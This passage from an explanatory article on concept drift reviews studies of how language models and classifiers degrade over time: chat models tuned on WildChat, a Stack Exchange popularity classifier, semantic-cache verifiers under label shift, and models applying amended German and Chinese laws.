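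Low decay is a poor reason to choose a model, though. A network at 69% on a two-way choice has only 19 points to lose before it is guessing, and even after its larger fall the convolutional network still got 79% of later portraits right against 62%. The Amazon results show the same thing for text, with error as the measure, so lower is better:

| Model for Amazon ratings | Error, own period | Error, later periods | Decay |
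|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Small network that ignores word order | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| DeBERTa-v3, pretrained and frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |

The small Transformer and the small recurrent network decayed faster than DeBERTa-v3 but still had the two lowest errors of all 19 models on later reviews. The ranking therefore did not invert on average, although Holzinger and Colletti write that it does far enough into the future. Some inversion does appear among models trained only on the first half of 2014, where the recurrent networks fell behind the networks that ignore word order.

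A model's steadiness on one task did not carry over to another either. DeBERTa-v3 decayed least on Amazon reviews, but on the arXiv papers it lost 6.5 points when most models lost about 3. Most yearbook models trained on portraits up to 1978 had negative decay, meaning they did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. This again shows how much the results in a row depend on the difficulty of the test years. The networks differed in size as well as design, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

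The evidence on whether larger models hold up better over time is mixed. Liu and Ritter, and separately Agarwal and Nenkova, found that larger versions of a model generally held up better on labelled tasks, while Lazaridou and colleagues found that the perplexity of larger language models worsened as fast as that of smaller ones. In Nylund and colleagues' T5 experiments, perplexity on news worsened by 0.5% a year for the largest model and 1.7% for the smallest. However, they fine-tuned the larger models by training only a small number of added weights, which may have limited how closely those models fitted one year.

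No model design is reliably steady from year to year, so recent test results are a better guide. Thomas and colleagues scored 19 open models and variants on 12 dated datasets and tried to predict each model's score for the next year. The typical error was 3.1 percentage points when they used the average of all past years and 2.0 when they used only the latest year. The worst case was classifying arXiv papers from their titles. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest long-run average going into all eleven target years, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was the best model in ten of them.

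## Chat models tuned on past users' requests

Most requests to a chatbot allow many good replies, whereas a party label or a star rating has one right answer. Testing whether a model tuned on old requests handles new ones less well therefore requires comparing replies. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built a test framework called LENS that does this with real conversations and a second language model as the judge.

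The conversations come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million chats gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models if they agreed to share their chats. Seegmiller and Preum took the first request and reply from each English conversation and removed repeated requests, which left 479,000 pairs. A small model trained on these pairs learns to reply as OpenAI's models did.

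### The older model and the oracle

Seegmiller and Preum sorted the pairs by date and split them into 12 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 11. They call the buckets months, but each one holds about 40,000 requests, so the number of days it covers varies.

For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model. The older copy trained on 10,000 pairs drawn at random from the buckets up to some month. The other, which they call the oracle, trained on 10,000 pairs from all buckets up to and including the test month. Both copies answered the same 100 requests from the test month, none of which the oracle had trained on. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose the better reply or declared a tie. The older copy's *loss rate* is the share of these comparisons it lost.

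The paper's example compares a copy of Qwen2.5-7B tuned on months 0 to 3 with an oracle tuned on months 0 to 7, on requests from month 7. The older model lost 53% of the comparisons, won 30% and tied 15%. With only 100 requests and a 95% margin of error, the true gap could be between about 6 and 40 points, so a single test like this is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

Both models were tuned on the same number of examples, so the older model's worse result wasn't due to a smaller training set. But "oracle" is a generous name for the other model, because on average half of its 10,000 examples came from the same four months as the older model's, and only about 1,250 came from month 7. A model tuned on month 7 alone might have outperformed the older one by more.

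Seegmiller and Preum tested 64 such pairings of training and test periods. They also tested 56 pairings between groups of users, sorted by when they first appeared and how many requests they sent a day, and 72 between regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo. For the user and region pairings, the oracle trained only on data from the group or region that supplied the test requests. The 192 pairings used 27 training sets, and fine-tuning three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each set produced 81 models.

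### Measuring a shift without labels

An operator usually has new requests long before anyone has judged the replies to them. *Label-free* measures use only the requests, comparing a sample of old ones with a sample of new ones. The main one in LENS is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It works as follows:

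1. A language model turns each request into an embedding. LENS uses the model under test and averages its internal vectors over all the tokens of the request.
2. A clustering algorithm pools the two samples and sorts the embeddings into groups of similar requests.
3. Counting the share of each sample in each group gives two histograms, $P$ for the old requests and $Q$ for the new.
4. The software mixes the histograms in every proportion, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and measures how far each original is from the mixture.

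Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then gives one point on a curve,

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right),$$

and MAUVE is the area under that curve. It is 1 when the histograms match and close to 0 when they barely overlap. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the score falls as they move apart.

Suppose the phone company's requests fall into two groups, and the split between plans and bills moves from 60/40 to 30/70. An equal mixture of the old and new histograms is 45/55. The old histogram's KL divergence from this mixture is 0.045 nats and the new one's is 0.047, so with $c = 5$ the point on the curve is (0.79, 0.80). The area under the curve is about 0.90. Halving one group's share can therefore leave the score fairly high.

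MAUVE averaged 0.54 across the time settings and 0.96 across random splits of the same collection, whose samples differ only by chance. The requests clearly changed, but 0.54 has no meaning on its own, because a different $c$ would give a different number. Pillutla and colleagues advise using MAUVE only to compare scores computed with identical settings. They also recommend a few thousand texts per sample, but LENS used 1,000. According to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), small samples inflate the score, so 0.54 probably understates the shift. The comparison with 0.96 is still fair because the random splits had the same sample size, but a company couldn't use 0.54 as an alarm level for its own logs.

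The regions scored 0.05, which may mean only that the two samples differ in some consistent way, not that people in Massachusetts and Moscow had almost nothing in common. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival measure in *SOL*, computed MAUVE from averaged vectors, as LENS does. They found that inserting a stray token at a rate of 10% was enough to push the score close to zero, and that the score no longer distinguished moderate damage from severe.

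LENS includes three other label-free measures. Two of them, one based on embeddings and one on shared word sequences, also showed more change over time than between random splits. The third, perplexity, hardly distinguished change over time from random splits, and it was slightly *lower* for requests from a different user group than for a random sample. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that they could predict nearly all requests well.

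Label-free measures of requests, including all four here, can detect virtual drift but not real drift, and better statistics can't remove this limit. If the phone company replaces its 4G plan and customers go on asking the same questions, MAUVE stays near its random baseline even though the old model's replies are wrong.

### Where the 73% comes from

Seegmiller and Preum's headline result is an average loss rate of 73%. The average covers three very different kinds of test:

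| Difference between training and test | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The rows add up to between 97% and 99%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

The top row is the relevant one for concept drift, and it shows a modest effect. Two equally good models with the same share of ties would each win about 41% of the comparisons, so the oracle's 44% is not far from parity. The oracle won 54.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. Its lead is probably not chance, since it appeared with all three base models, at 4 points for Llama and about 9 for each Qwen model. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. As the lag between training and test grew, the loss rate also tended to rise, while MAUVE fell.

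As with Agarwal and Nenkova's labelled tasks, comparing models within one test period doesn't show whether the old model's own replies got worse. A loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing reply was, so a slightly clumsier reply counts the same as a useless one.

The results for user groups and regions are harder to believe. Two copies of one base model, tuned on equal amounts of chat data, would normally each win a fair number of comparisons by chance, yet here the visiting model won only one or two in a hundred. Repeated requests from the same people could be part of the cause. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests themselves out of the oracle's training data, but they describe no step to keep out other requests from the same people. Heavy users in WildChat often resend one template with small changes, so an oracle could have trained on near copies of its test requests.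 The regional results may also partly reflect individual users, since both Pennsylvania requests printed in the paper ask for a script about college sport.

Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE on random splits but did not report a loss rate for models trained on them, which would be a helpful control. If two such models did not perform about equally well, the difference would come from the procedure rather than the users.

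The table is also evidence against using MAUVE to predict harm. By this measure, user groups differed less than time periods did, yet models lost twice as often when tested on a different user group as when tested on a different time period. The MAUVE score between requests from Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average across time periods, but the model tuned on Tokyo requests lost 77% of its comparisons when tested on California requests.

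### What changed in the requests

Seegmiller and Preum present LENS as a study of virtual drift. They didn't test whether the right replies stayed the same, but that is plausible for WildChat. Zhao and colleagues classed 62% of a sample of its English conversations as help with writing and only 6% as requests for facts, and a good short story is less likely than a price to go out of date.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later requests to see what had changed. The later ones tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. In one pair, the month 4 request is "Make up sentences with this word: impartial", while the month 9 request is a long one that tells the model to act as a prompt writer for the image generator Midjourney and follow a fixed layout.

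This is weak evidence of a general trend, because Seegmiller and Preum chose the pairs for contrast. They took the earlier requests from the 10% most typical of the old data and the later ones from the 10% least typical of it, which would make almost any two periods look different. The Midjourney request may also reflect the spread of one popular template, since *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, found that such requests form a distinct cluster in WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum call the reading exploratory.

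Larger counts give better evidence that the mix of requests changed than that users' writing style did. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a language model to classify conversations up to August 2024 from an extended version of WildChat. Requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of the total, and simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. The paper contradicts itself on the length of users' sentences, reporting a slight fall in one section and a rise in another.

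Hicke and Tomlinson also studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, where they could follow individual users. Factual questions fell from 62% of requests to 49%, while text generation nearly doubled, to 12%. Existing users changed little, and most of the shift came from new users with different habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that WildChat users settle into their ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. For a deployed model, a wave of sign-ups may therefore be a better warning of drift than the passing of time. WildChat is a doubtful guide to ordinary customers, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and some of its traffic looks like automated scripts.

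### Newer requests or better teachers

LENS holds the base model, the number of examples and the training procedure fixed, but not which models wrote the replies in the training data, and that changed a great deal. WildChat's replies came from six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, but from January 2024 it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. Seegmiller and Preum took replies from all versions without balancing them, so an oracle for one of the last buckets learned from more GPT-4 replies than an older model did.

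The choice of teacher can make a large difference. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, collected new replies to WildChat's requests from more than 50 open models, then tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the replies of six of them. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model, the copies' win rates ranged from 13% to 41%. A difference between teachers could easily produce the 7-point gap in LENS, even if users' requests had not changed at all.

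Better teachers can't explain the results for user groups and regions, because those tests run in both directions. If Tokyo's users had received better replies, the Tokyo model would have lost less on California's requests, and the California model would have lost more on Tokyo's. The time tests cover only older models on newer requests. Testing the newer models on month 0 requests would have helped to separate the two explanations, because if a newer model won there too, its advantage would come from something other than newer requests.

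Using GPT-4o as the judge adds to the problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models favour students of related models. It measures this bias as the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its related student exceeds the average of that rate and an unrelated judge's rate for the same student. When GPT and Gemini models judged students of other models in their own series, such as GPT-4-turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, the bias was 8.9%. When the models were less closely related, such as with GPT-3.5 as the judge, it was 2.8%. The bias was larger for small students than for large ones. Every student in LENS learned from OpenAI models, so much of the bias should cancel out, but GPT-4o may still prefer the newer students' style because their training included more GPT-4 output.

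Seegmiller and Preum instructed GPT-4o to ignore the length and order of the replies, but it may not have done so, and they don't report swapping the order or checking a sample of verdicts against human judgement. Feuer and Hegde's collection would allow a cleaner experiment. Someone could repeat the time tests using a single open model's replies to all of WildChat's requests and a judge from an unrelated model family. Any remaining gap between the older models and the oracles would be much better evidence of drift in what people ask.

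## Fine-tuned classifiers on live streams of questions

A website's own records can show whether a classifier was right, whereas choosing the better of two chatbot replies is partly a matter of taste. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, used such records to track a frozen classifier's performance week by week for a year. Their paper proposes an arrangement in which AI companies submit questions that are hard for their models to question-and-answer forums, and each forum publishes those it expects to interest its members. To simulate the forum's side, they needed a classifier that predicts from a question's text whether the question will attract many views.

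### A year of Stack Exchange questions

The questions came from five Stack Exchange forums, with about four-fifths from Stack Overflow, the forum for programmers. Fono and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on questions posted between late April and late July 2024. They labeled the 40% of questions with the most views as positive and the 40% with the fewest as negative, and left out the middle 20%. They then tested one frozen copy on questions from each of the next 52 weeks. For comparison, they retrained the classifier every 13 weeks on all the questions collected so far.

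They measured ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen popular question a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The frozen copy started at about 0.76 and fell steadily to below 0.45. The retrained classifier mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, and rose to about 0.80 when they retrained it in weeks 13, 26 and 39.

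The frozen copy thus lost its whole advantage over guessing within a year, much faster than the roughly linear yearly declines in most of the labelled tasks above. Its AUC ended up under 0.45, which suggests that some clues reversed, so that wording typical of popular questions in spring 2024 was more typical of unpopular ones a year later. If the old clues had only stopped working, the AUC would probably have settled near 0.5, the level of chance. A reversal would be real drift, and it is plausible on a forum where fashions in software decide what people look up. The paper prints popular questions from May 2025, including one about Claude Code and another about an MCP server. Both are tools for AI agents that came out after the frozen copy's training period.

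Some of the decline may come from the labels instead. The paper lists ten questions with very high view counts and ten with very low ones, after an adjustment meant to make different weeks comparable. All the high ones date from May 2025 and all the low ones from September 2024, so the adjustment does not seem to have fully worked, and a question's label may depend partly on its posting date.

The benefit of retraining is also hard to attribute to fresh data alone. By week 39 the retrained classifier had been trained on about a year of questions and the frozen copy on only three months, and more data would help even without drift. The peaks of 0.80 also look suspicious, because the AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.15 soon after each one. The peaks may have occurred because the retraining data included questions from the week of the test. Even without them, the retrained classifier's AUC was at least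 0.20 higher than the frozen copy's by the end of the year.

### Checking whether a saved answer fits a new question

Companies that receive many similar questions can save money with a *semantic cache*, which stores past answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. But similar questions can need different answers. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of pausing a subscription and cancelling it. They tested a *verifier*, a small classifier that reads the new question and the saved answer together and scores how well they fit. Xin runs a commercial service built on these methods, though the paper reports the methods' failures in detail.

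The system compares the embeddings of the new and old questions. If their similarity is 0.97 or more, it reuses the saved answer at once. If the similarity is below a lower limit, such as 0.80, it sends the question to the language model for a new answer. The verifier decides only the cases in between, which Xin and Abouelseoud call the gray zone.

For each dataset, they fine-tuned the verifier on the first 70% of the gray-zone cases and tested it on the last 30%, as an operator who trains on past traffic would. A case is positive if the saved answer is right for the new question.

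| Source of the questions | Training cases | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts (LM Arena) | 11,271 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Web search queries | 60,398 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Quora questions | 11,928 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Tweets to Amazon's support account | 4,361 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Tweets to Comcast's support account | 2,579 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

On the first three datasets, which are research benchmarks, the gain carried over to the cache. At equal error rates, the system with the fine-tuned verifier answered more requests from storage than one that relied on similarity alone at all 18 settings where the verifier's threshold was chosen on earlier traffic. Its largest lead on a dataset ranged from 0.9 percentage points on Quora to 6.9 on the chatbot prompts. Without fine-tuning, the verifier did worse than similarity alone at five of the six settings on search queries.

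Training took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor for the chatbot prompts and under six minutes for the search queries. The benchmarks came with labels, but a company would have to collect its own from audits or users' feedback. Some of those labels can be wrong. When Xin and Abouelseoud flipped training labels at random, fine-tuning still helped on all three benchmarks with 30% of the labels wrong, but made performance worse at 40%.

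### How long one fine-tune lasts

To see how long the gain lasts, Xin and Abouelseoud split each benchmark's gray-zone cases, in order, into eight equal chunks. They fine-tuned a separate verifier on each chunk, froze it, and tested it on that chunk and every later one. The table shows the average gain in AUC over the untuned verifier. Distance is the number of chunks from the training chunk to the test chunk, so distance 0 is the training chunk itself.

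| Source of the questions | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 4 | Distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.193 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.129 |
| Search queries | 0.308 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| Quora questions | 0.298 | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.069 |

The verifier loses much of its advantage at the first step, and then the remaining advantage roughly levels off. The initial drop is poor evidence of drift because at distance 0 the verifier is scoring its own training cases, some of which it has memorised. No operator will see such results on new traffic.

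An operator who retrains after every chunk still uses the verifier at distance 1, so the useful comparison is between distances 1 and 7. With six more chunks between training and use, the verifier loses 0.026 on search queries, about a third of the gain, and 0.020 on Quora. It loses nothing on chatbot prompts. The figures for distance 7 are rough because each comes from a single pair of chunks.

The number of labels mattered more than their age. In a separate test on search queries, fine-tuning raised AUC by 0.029 with 4,000 cases and by 0.143 with all 60,398. An operator with traffic like this would do better to add to the old labels than to replace them. But the benchmarks are a weak test of change over calendar time, because the chunks are slices of fixed research datasets. In the chatbot dataset, for example, a language model wrote up to 23 paraphrases of each question.

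### Support tweets and the share of positives

The support tweets have real dates. The Amazon tweets date from June 2015 to October 2017, and those for Comcast, an American telecom company, date from July 2014 to December 2017. Nobody had labelled which questions had the same answer, so Xin and Abouelseoud treated two questions as equivalent if the company had sent nearly identical replies to both.

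Fine-tuning helped a little on Amazon's tweets but seriously hurt performance on Comcast's. More training data did not fully fix the Comcast verifier. Its AUC was 0.295, far below chance, with 2,000 cases, and it recovered only partly with the full set. In a repeat of the test with eight chunks, the harm grew with distance instead of levelling off, from 0.19 at three chunks to 0.24 at five.

Xin and Abouelseoud blame a change in the share of positive cases, which was 1.0% in Comcast's training period and 5.2% in the test period. At Amazon the share moved only from 1.5% to 1.0%. A change in this share can ruin a classifier's results even if the classifier works exactly as before. Suppose a phone company's verifier approves 90% of the saved answers that fit (its true positive rate, TPR) and 10% of those that do not (its false positive rate, FPR). *Precision* is the share of approved answers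 that really fit. If $\pi$ is the share of all cases in which the saved answer fits, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

For 1,000 requests, this gives:

| Share of saved answers that fit | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |

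After the change, half of the reused answers are wrong. An operator tracking accuracy would not notice, because the verifier is still right nine times in ten. AUC would not change either, because it compares one positive case with one negative case and does not depend on how many there are of each.

This example is label shift in the strict sense. An operator who knows the new share of positive cases can correct for it without retraining. If the verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the operator can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a fit by the new odds of a positive case and dividing by the old odds. In this example the correction divides the odds by nine, so a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, becomes 0.5. The operator can then approve only answers whose corrected probability is high enough.

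Label shift alone cannot explain what happened at Comcast, however. The share of positives rose, which by itself would have improved precision and could not have lowered AUC. The published figures suggest two other causes. First, at a positive rate of 1.0%, the 2,579 training cases contained only about 26 positives, which is very little to learn from. Second, the task changed. The untuned verifier's AUC was between 0.39 and 0.57, close to guessing, in the first six of the eight chunks, and above 0.80 in the last two. Xin and Abouelseoud suspect that Comcast's replies became more standardised. Because their labels depend on near-identical replies, this would change which cases count as positive even if customers kept asking the same things. Such a change is real drift, and a verifier fine-tuned on the early years would have learned patterns that no longer held.

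### A change-point test on the labels

Xin and Abouelseoud found that they could detect the change from the labels alone. They took the test-period labels in chronological order and ran two *change-point tests*, which are used to find when the statistics of a sequence shift.

One test split Comcast's 1,106 labels into eight groups of about 138 and compared the share of positives in each with the share in the training period. Seven positives in a group of 138, against 26 in 2,579, would give a z-score of about 4.2, well over the 2.6 needed for significance at the test's 1% level. The test raised its first alarm at the fifth group, with a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-20}$, but raised none on Amazon's tweets.

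The *Page–Hinkley test* reads one label at a time, so it is closer to how a live monitor would work. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, let $p_0$ be the share of positives in the training period, and let $\delta$ be a small tolerance. In its usual form for detecting a rise, the test keeps a running sum,

$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_0 - \delta),$$

and raises an alarm when $m_n$ is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. Xin and Abouelseoud set $\delta$ to 0.005 and $\lambda$ to 8. With a training share of 1.0%, each positive adds about 0.985 and each negative subtracts about 0.015. The sum therefore drifts slowly downwards while positives are rare and climbs when they become common. The alarm came at label 664, also in the fifth group, and again there was none for Amazon.

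Such a monitor needs almost no extra computation, but it needs many labels. If the share of positives jumped from 1.0% to a steady 5.2%, the sum would take a little over 200 labels on average to reach the alarm, or about three weeks for a company that audits ten cases a day. The experiment also used a label for every gray-zone case, whereas a live system usually gets feedback only on the answers it served. The share of positives among those answers depends on the verifier's decisions, so the operator would have to audit some of the rejected answers too.

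The test would also miss real drift that leaves the share of positives unchanged. If a company changed its cancellation policy and its pausing policy in opposite ways, the number of saved answers that fit might stay the same even though different answers fit. The operator also cannot tell from an alarm which fix is needed, since a corrected threshold is enough after a pure label shift, while a change like Comcast's requires new labelled cases. Two companies, one with a failure and one without, are too few to show how often the monitor would be right.

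### What can serve while new labels are scarce

After an alarm, the operator has an old model that may do harm and too few new labels to train a better one. At Comcast, returning to the untuned verifier would have been the best choice, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.68. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, build this kind of fallback into their system. It combines a general large language model, a compact model trained on experts' labels, and a switch that sends each prediction to whichever model is doing better at the time. The compact model improves through *active learning*, in which software picks the examples whose labels should help most and experts label only those.

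On five legal and biomedical datasets, the general model did better at the start and just after a shift, and the compact model overtook it as labels accumulated. Lu and colleagues then tested the whole system on two mental health datasets with simulated drift. The switch was right 96% to 98% of the time, and the system consistently outperformed either model alone. Real drift may be slower and harder for a switch to detect.

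*Human Still Wins over LLM* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by much the same group, gives an idea of how many labels the compact model needs. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four datasets with a T5 model of 220 million parameters, trained on 16 new labels at a time. The T5 model soon passed GPT-3.5, and on most of the datasets it roughly matched GPT-4 after several hundred labels. It started slowest on clauses from online terms of service, where about 90% of the test clauses belonged to none of the categories of unfair terms. For about 20 rounds, or some 320 labels, it put every clause in that majority class. It then learned the other categories fastest when the software picked the clauses for which its predictions were least certain. Random picking would be slower still at Comcast's early rate, because a batch of 16 cases would contain a positive only about 15% of the time.

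General models are now far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, so a small model probably needs more labels than it did then to match them, and on some tasks it may never do so. It is still cheaper, though. *Robust Online Inference Using Adaptive Model Switching* describes small models as far cheaper to serve and recommends switching once from the large model to the small one when traffic is stable. If the traffic drifts, the operator has to be ready to switch back.

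A general model is a good substitute for the fine-tuned one only when it can work out the right answer from the prompt. It can detect that a reply about pausing a subscription does not answer a question about cancelling one. But it has no information about a tariff the phone company withdrew last week unless someone supplies it. Without that information, the switch can only choose between two outdated models.

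## Answering questions about laws that have been amended

Statutes are useful for studying real drift, in which the correct answer to a question changes, because legislatures publish both the new wording and the date it takes effect. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's termination notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. A model trained in 2024 learned an answer that was correct at the time and will keep giving it after the change.

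In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested five language models on 312 questions built around such amendments. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its laws, so they used buzer.de, a private website that lists the wording of federal provisions with the dates each version was in force. The six statutes they drew on cover civil, commercial, building, income tax and general tax law, and criminal procedure.

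Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions. It compared two versions of a randomly chosen provision, checked that the amendment changed something of substance, such as a deadline or an amount, and wrote a case whose outcome depended on the version. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and kept 312 of three types:

- **Post-cutoff questions (115).** The facts date from after November 1, 2024, which is later than the tested models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date when their pretraining text ends. One asks whether a tenant's emailed objection of February 2025 is valid.
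- **Pre-amendment questions (113).** An older version governs the case. In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then but has been lawful since August 24, 2017.
- **Multi-provision questions (84).** These also concern old cases but need several provisions. In March 2020 an auditor negligently approves false accounts and the client loses €1.2 million. The law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million then and caps it at €1.5 million now.

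### Four ways of answering

Each model answered first without any sources and then with web search. In the other two settings it used *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Both versions of retrieval worked in five steps:

1. A pattern-matching rule extracts the date of the facts from the question.
2. The software excludes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.
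3. The model names the statute that applies.
4. Either the software finds the six passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, or the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.
5. The model answers with the full text of those provisions in its prompt.

A second Gemini model graded the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied, each from 0 to 1. Its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks for the outcome, then the percentage with full marks for the version.

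| Questions and model | No sources | Web search | Retrieval by contents | Retrieval by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff, GPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 73 | 83 / 75 |
| Post-cutoff, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 83 / 71 | 87 / 70 |
| Pre-amendment, GPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 56 |
| Pre-amendment, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 73 |
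| Pre-amendment, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 44 / 47 | 50 / 48 |
| Multi-provision, GPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 62 / 50 | 57 / 40 |
| Multi-provision, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 79 / 67 | 74 / 52 |
| Multi-provision, DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 45 / 32 | 39 / 30 |

GPT-5.1 scored 40% without sources, which is worse than it looks because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and random guessing would get about half of those right. The reviewers also rejected questions with the same outcome under both versions of the law, so a model that correctly applied the repealed rule would do worse than guessing. None of GPT-5.1's answers without sources got full marks for reasoning.

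The scores without sources are somewhat too low because the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, even though there were none, and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions. If every refusal scored zero, it correctly answered 45% of the questions it didn't refuse, compared with 35% overall.

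Retrieval roughly doubled or tripled the share of correct outcomes for most models, without any training. The two methods of finding provisions did not differ significantly on the post-cutoff questions, so the date filter probably matters more than the search method. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially on a subset of questions when they removed the filter, but they give no figure.

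Web search was less reliable. It raised Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 24% to 63% but GPT-5.1 only from 40% to 47%, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on old cases. The OpenAI and Anthropic models determined whether to search and what to search for, so some of this difference may come from how they used search.

### Wrong answers a user would see

A user will most likely not notice the error, because the model states the repealed rule with confidence. GPT-5.1 did not refuse any of the 115 post-cutoff questions, even though its prompt explicitly allowed refusals. A tenant who asked about the email would be told that the objection was invalid, and might give up a flat that the law let them keep.

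The opposite error is to apply the new rule to an old case. Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured this error in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), using 51,956 Chinese court judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Half of the judgments applied the Code and half applied the older statutes, which still govern many earlier events. Nine models had to name the provisions and versions that the court had applied. On samples of the cases, all nine scored above 70% when the Code governed and below 25% when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed. The Code kept much of the older wording, so some of these errors would not change who wins.

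The same models correctly identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and most could answer abstract questions about when the Code applies, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old cases from about 14% to nearly 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 15% even with the reminder.

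Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a bias towards recent law as mixed. They split the old cases at October 2014, and the models did significantly better on the later half only when using web search. But a superseded version of the law governs the cases in both halves, so a model that always applied current law would fail equally on both. This comparison therefore can't rule out the bias that Huang and colleagues found.

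An answer can also mix the old and new versions of a law. In the auditor's case, a model might quote the old cap of €1 million and then award the full €1.2 million. The German study doesn't count such mixtures separately, but *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does, using 1,709 revisions of medical guidelines. Given both the old recommendation and the updated evidence, the small model Qwen3-4B mixed old and new advice in 4.5% of its answers. That is uncommon, but a reader would find such an answer hard to spot because part of it is correct.

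### The date as a missing variable

The tenant's question has two dates: the day the tenant asks and the day the tenant sent the objection. Only the second determines the right answer. Write $x$ for the question without any date, $d$ for the date of the facts and $t$ for the date of asking. Then

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \sum_d p_t(d \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, d).$$

The last factor is the right answer for facts from a given date. It has no subscript $t$ because that answer is the same no matter when someone asks. The other factor is the mix of dates the questions are about, which changes constantly.

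Suppose that 30% of the tenants who ask in January 2025 whether their emailed objection is valid sent it after the new rule took effect, and that the share rises to 95% by December. The right answer to the undated question is then "yes" for 30% of tenants in January and 95% in December. This is real drift, and it is gradual even though the law changed overnight. In January, the answer has 0.61 nats of entropy that even a perfect model could not remove. If each tenant states when they sent the objection, the uncertainty disappears and the real drift becomes virtual, just as it does when every prompt includes the phone company's catalogue.

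A model given a date must also know what the law said on that date. The German questions all included the date of the facts, but the models still did badly without sources. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on Chinese law, the best of eight models named the version of a statute in force on a given date only 61% of the time.

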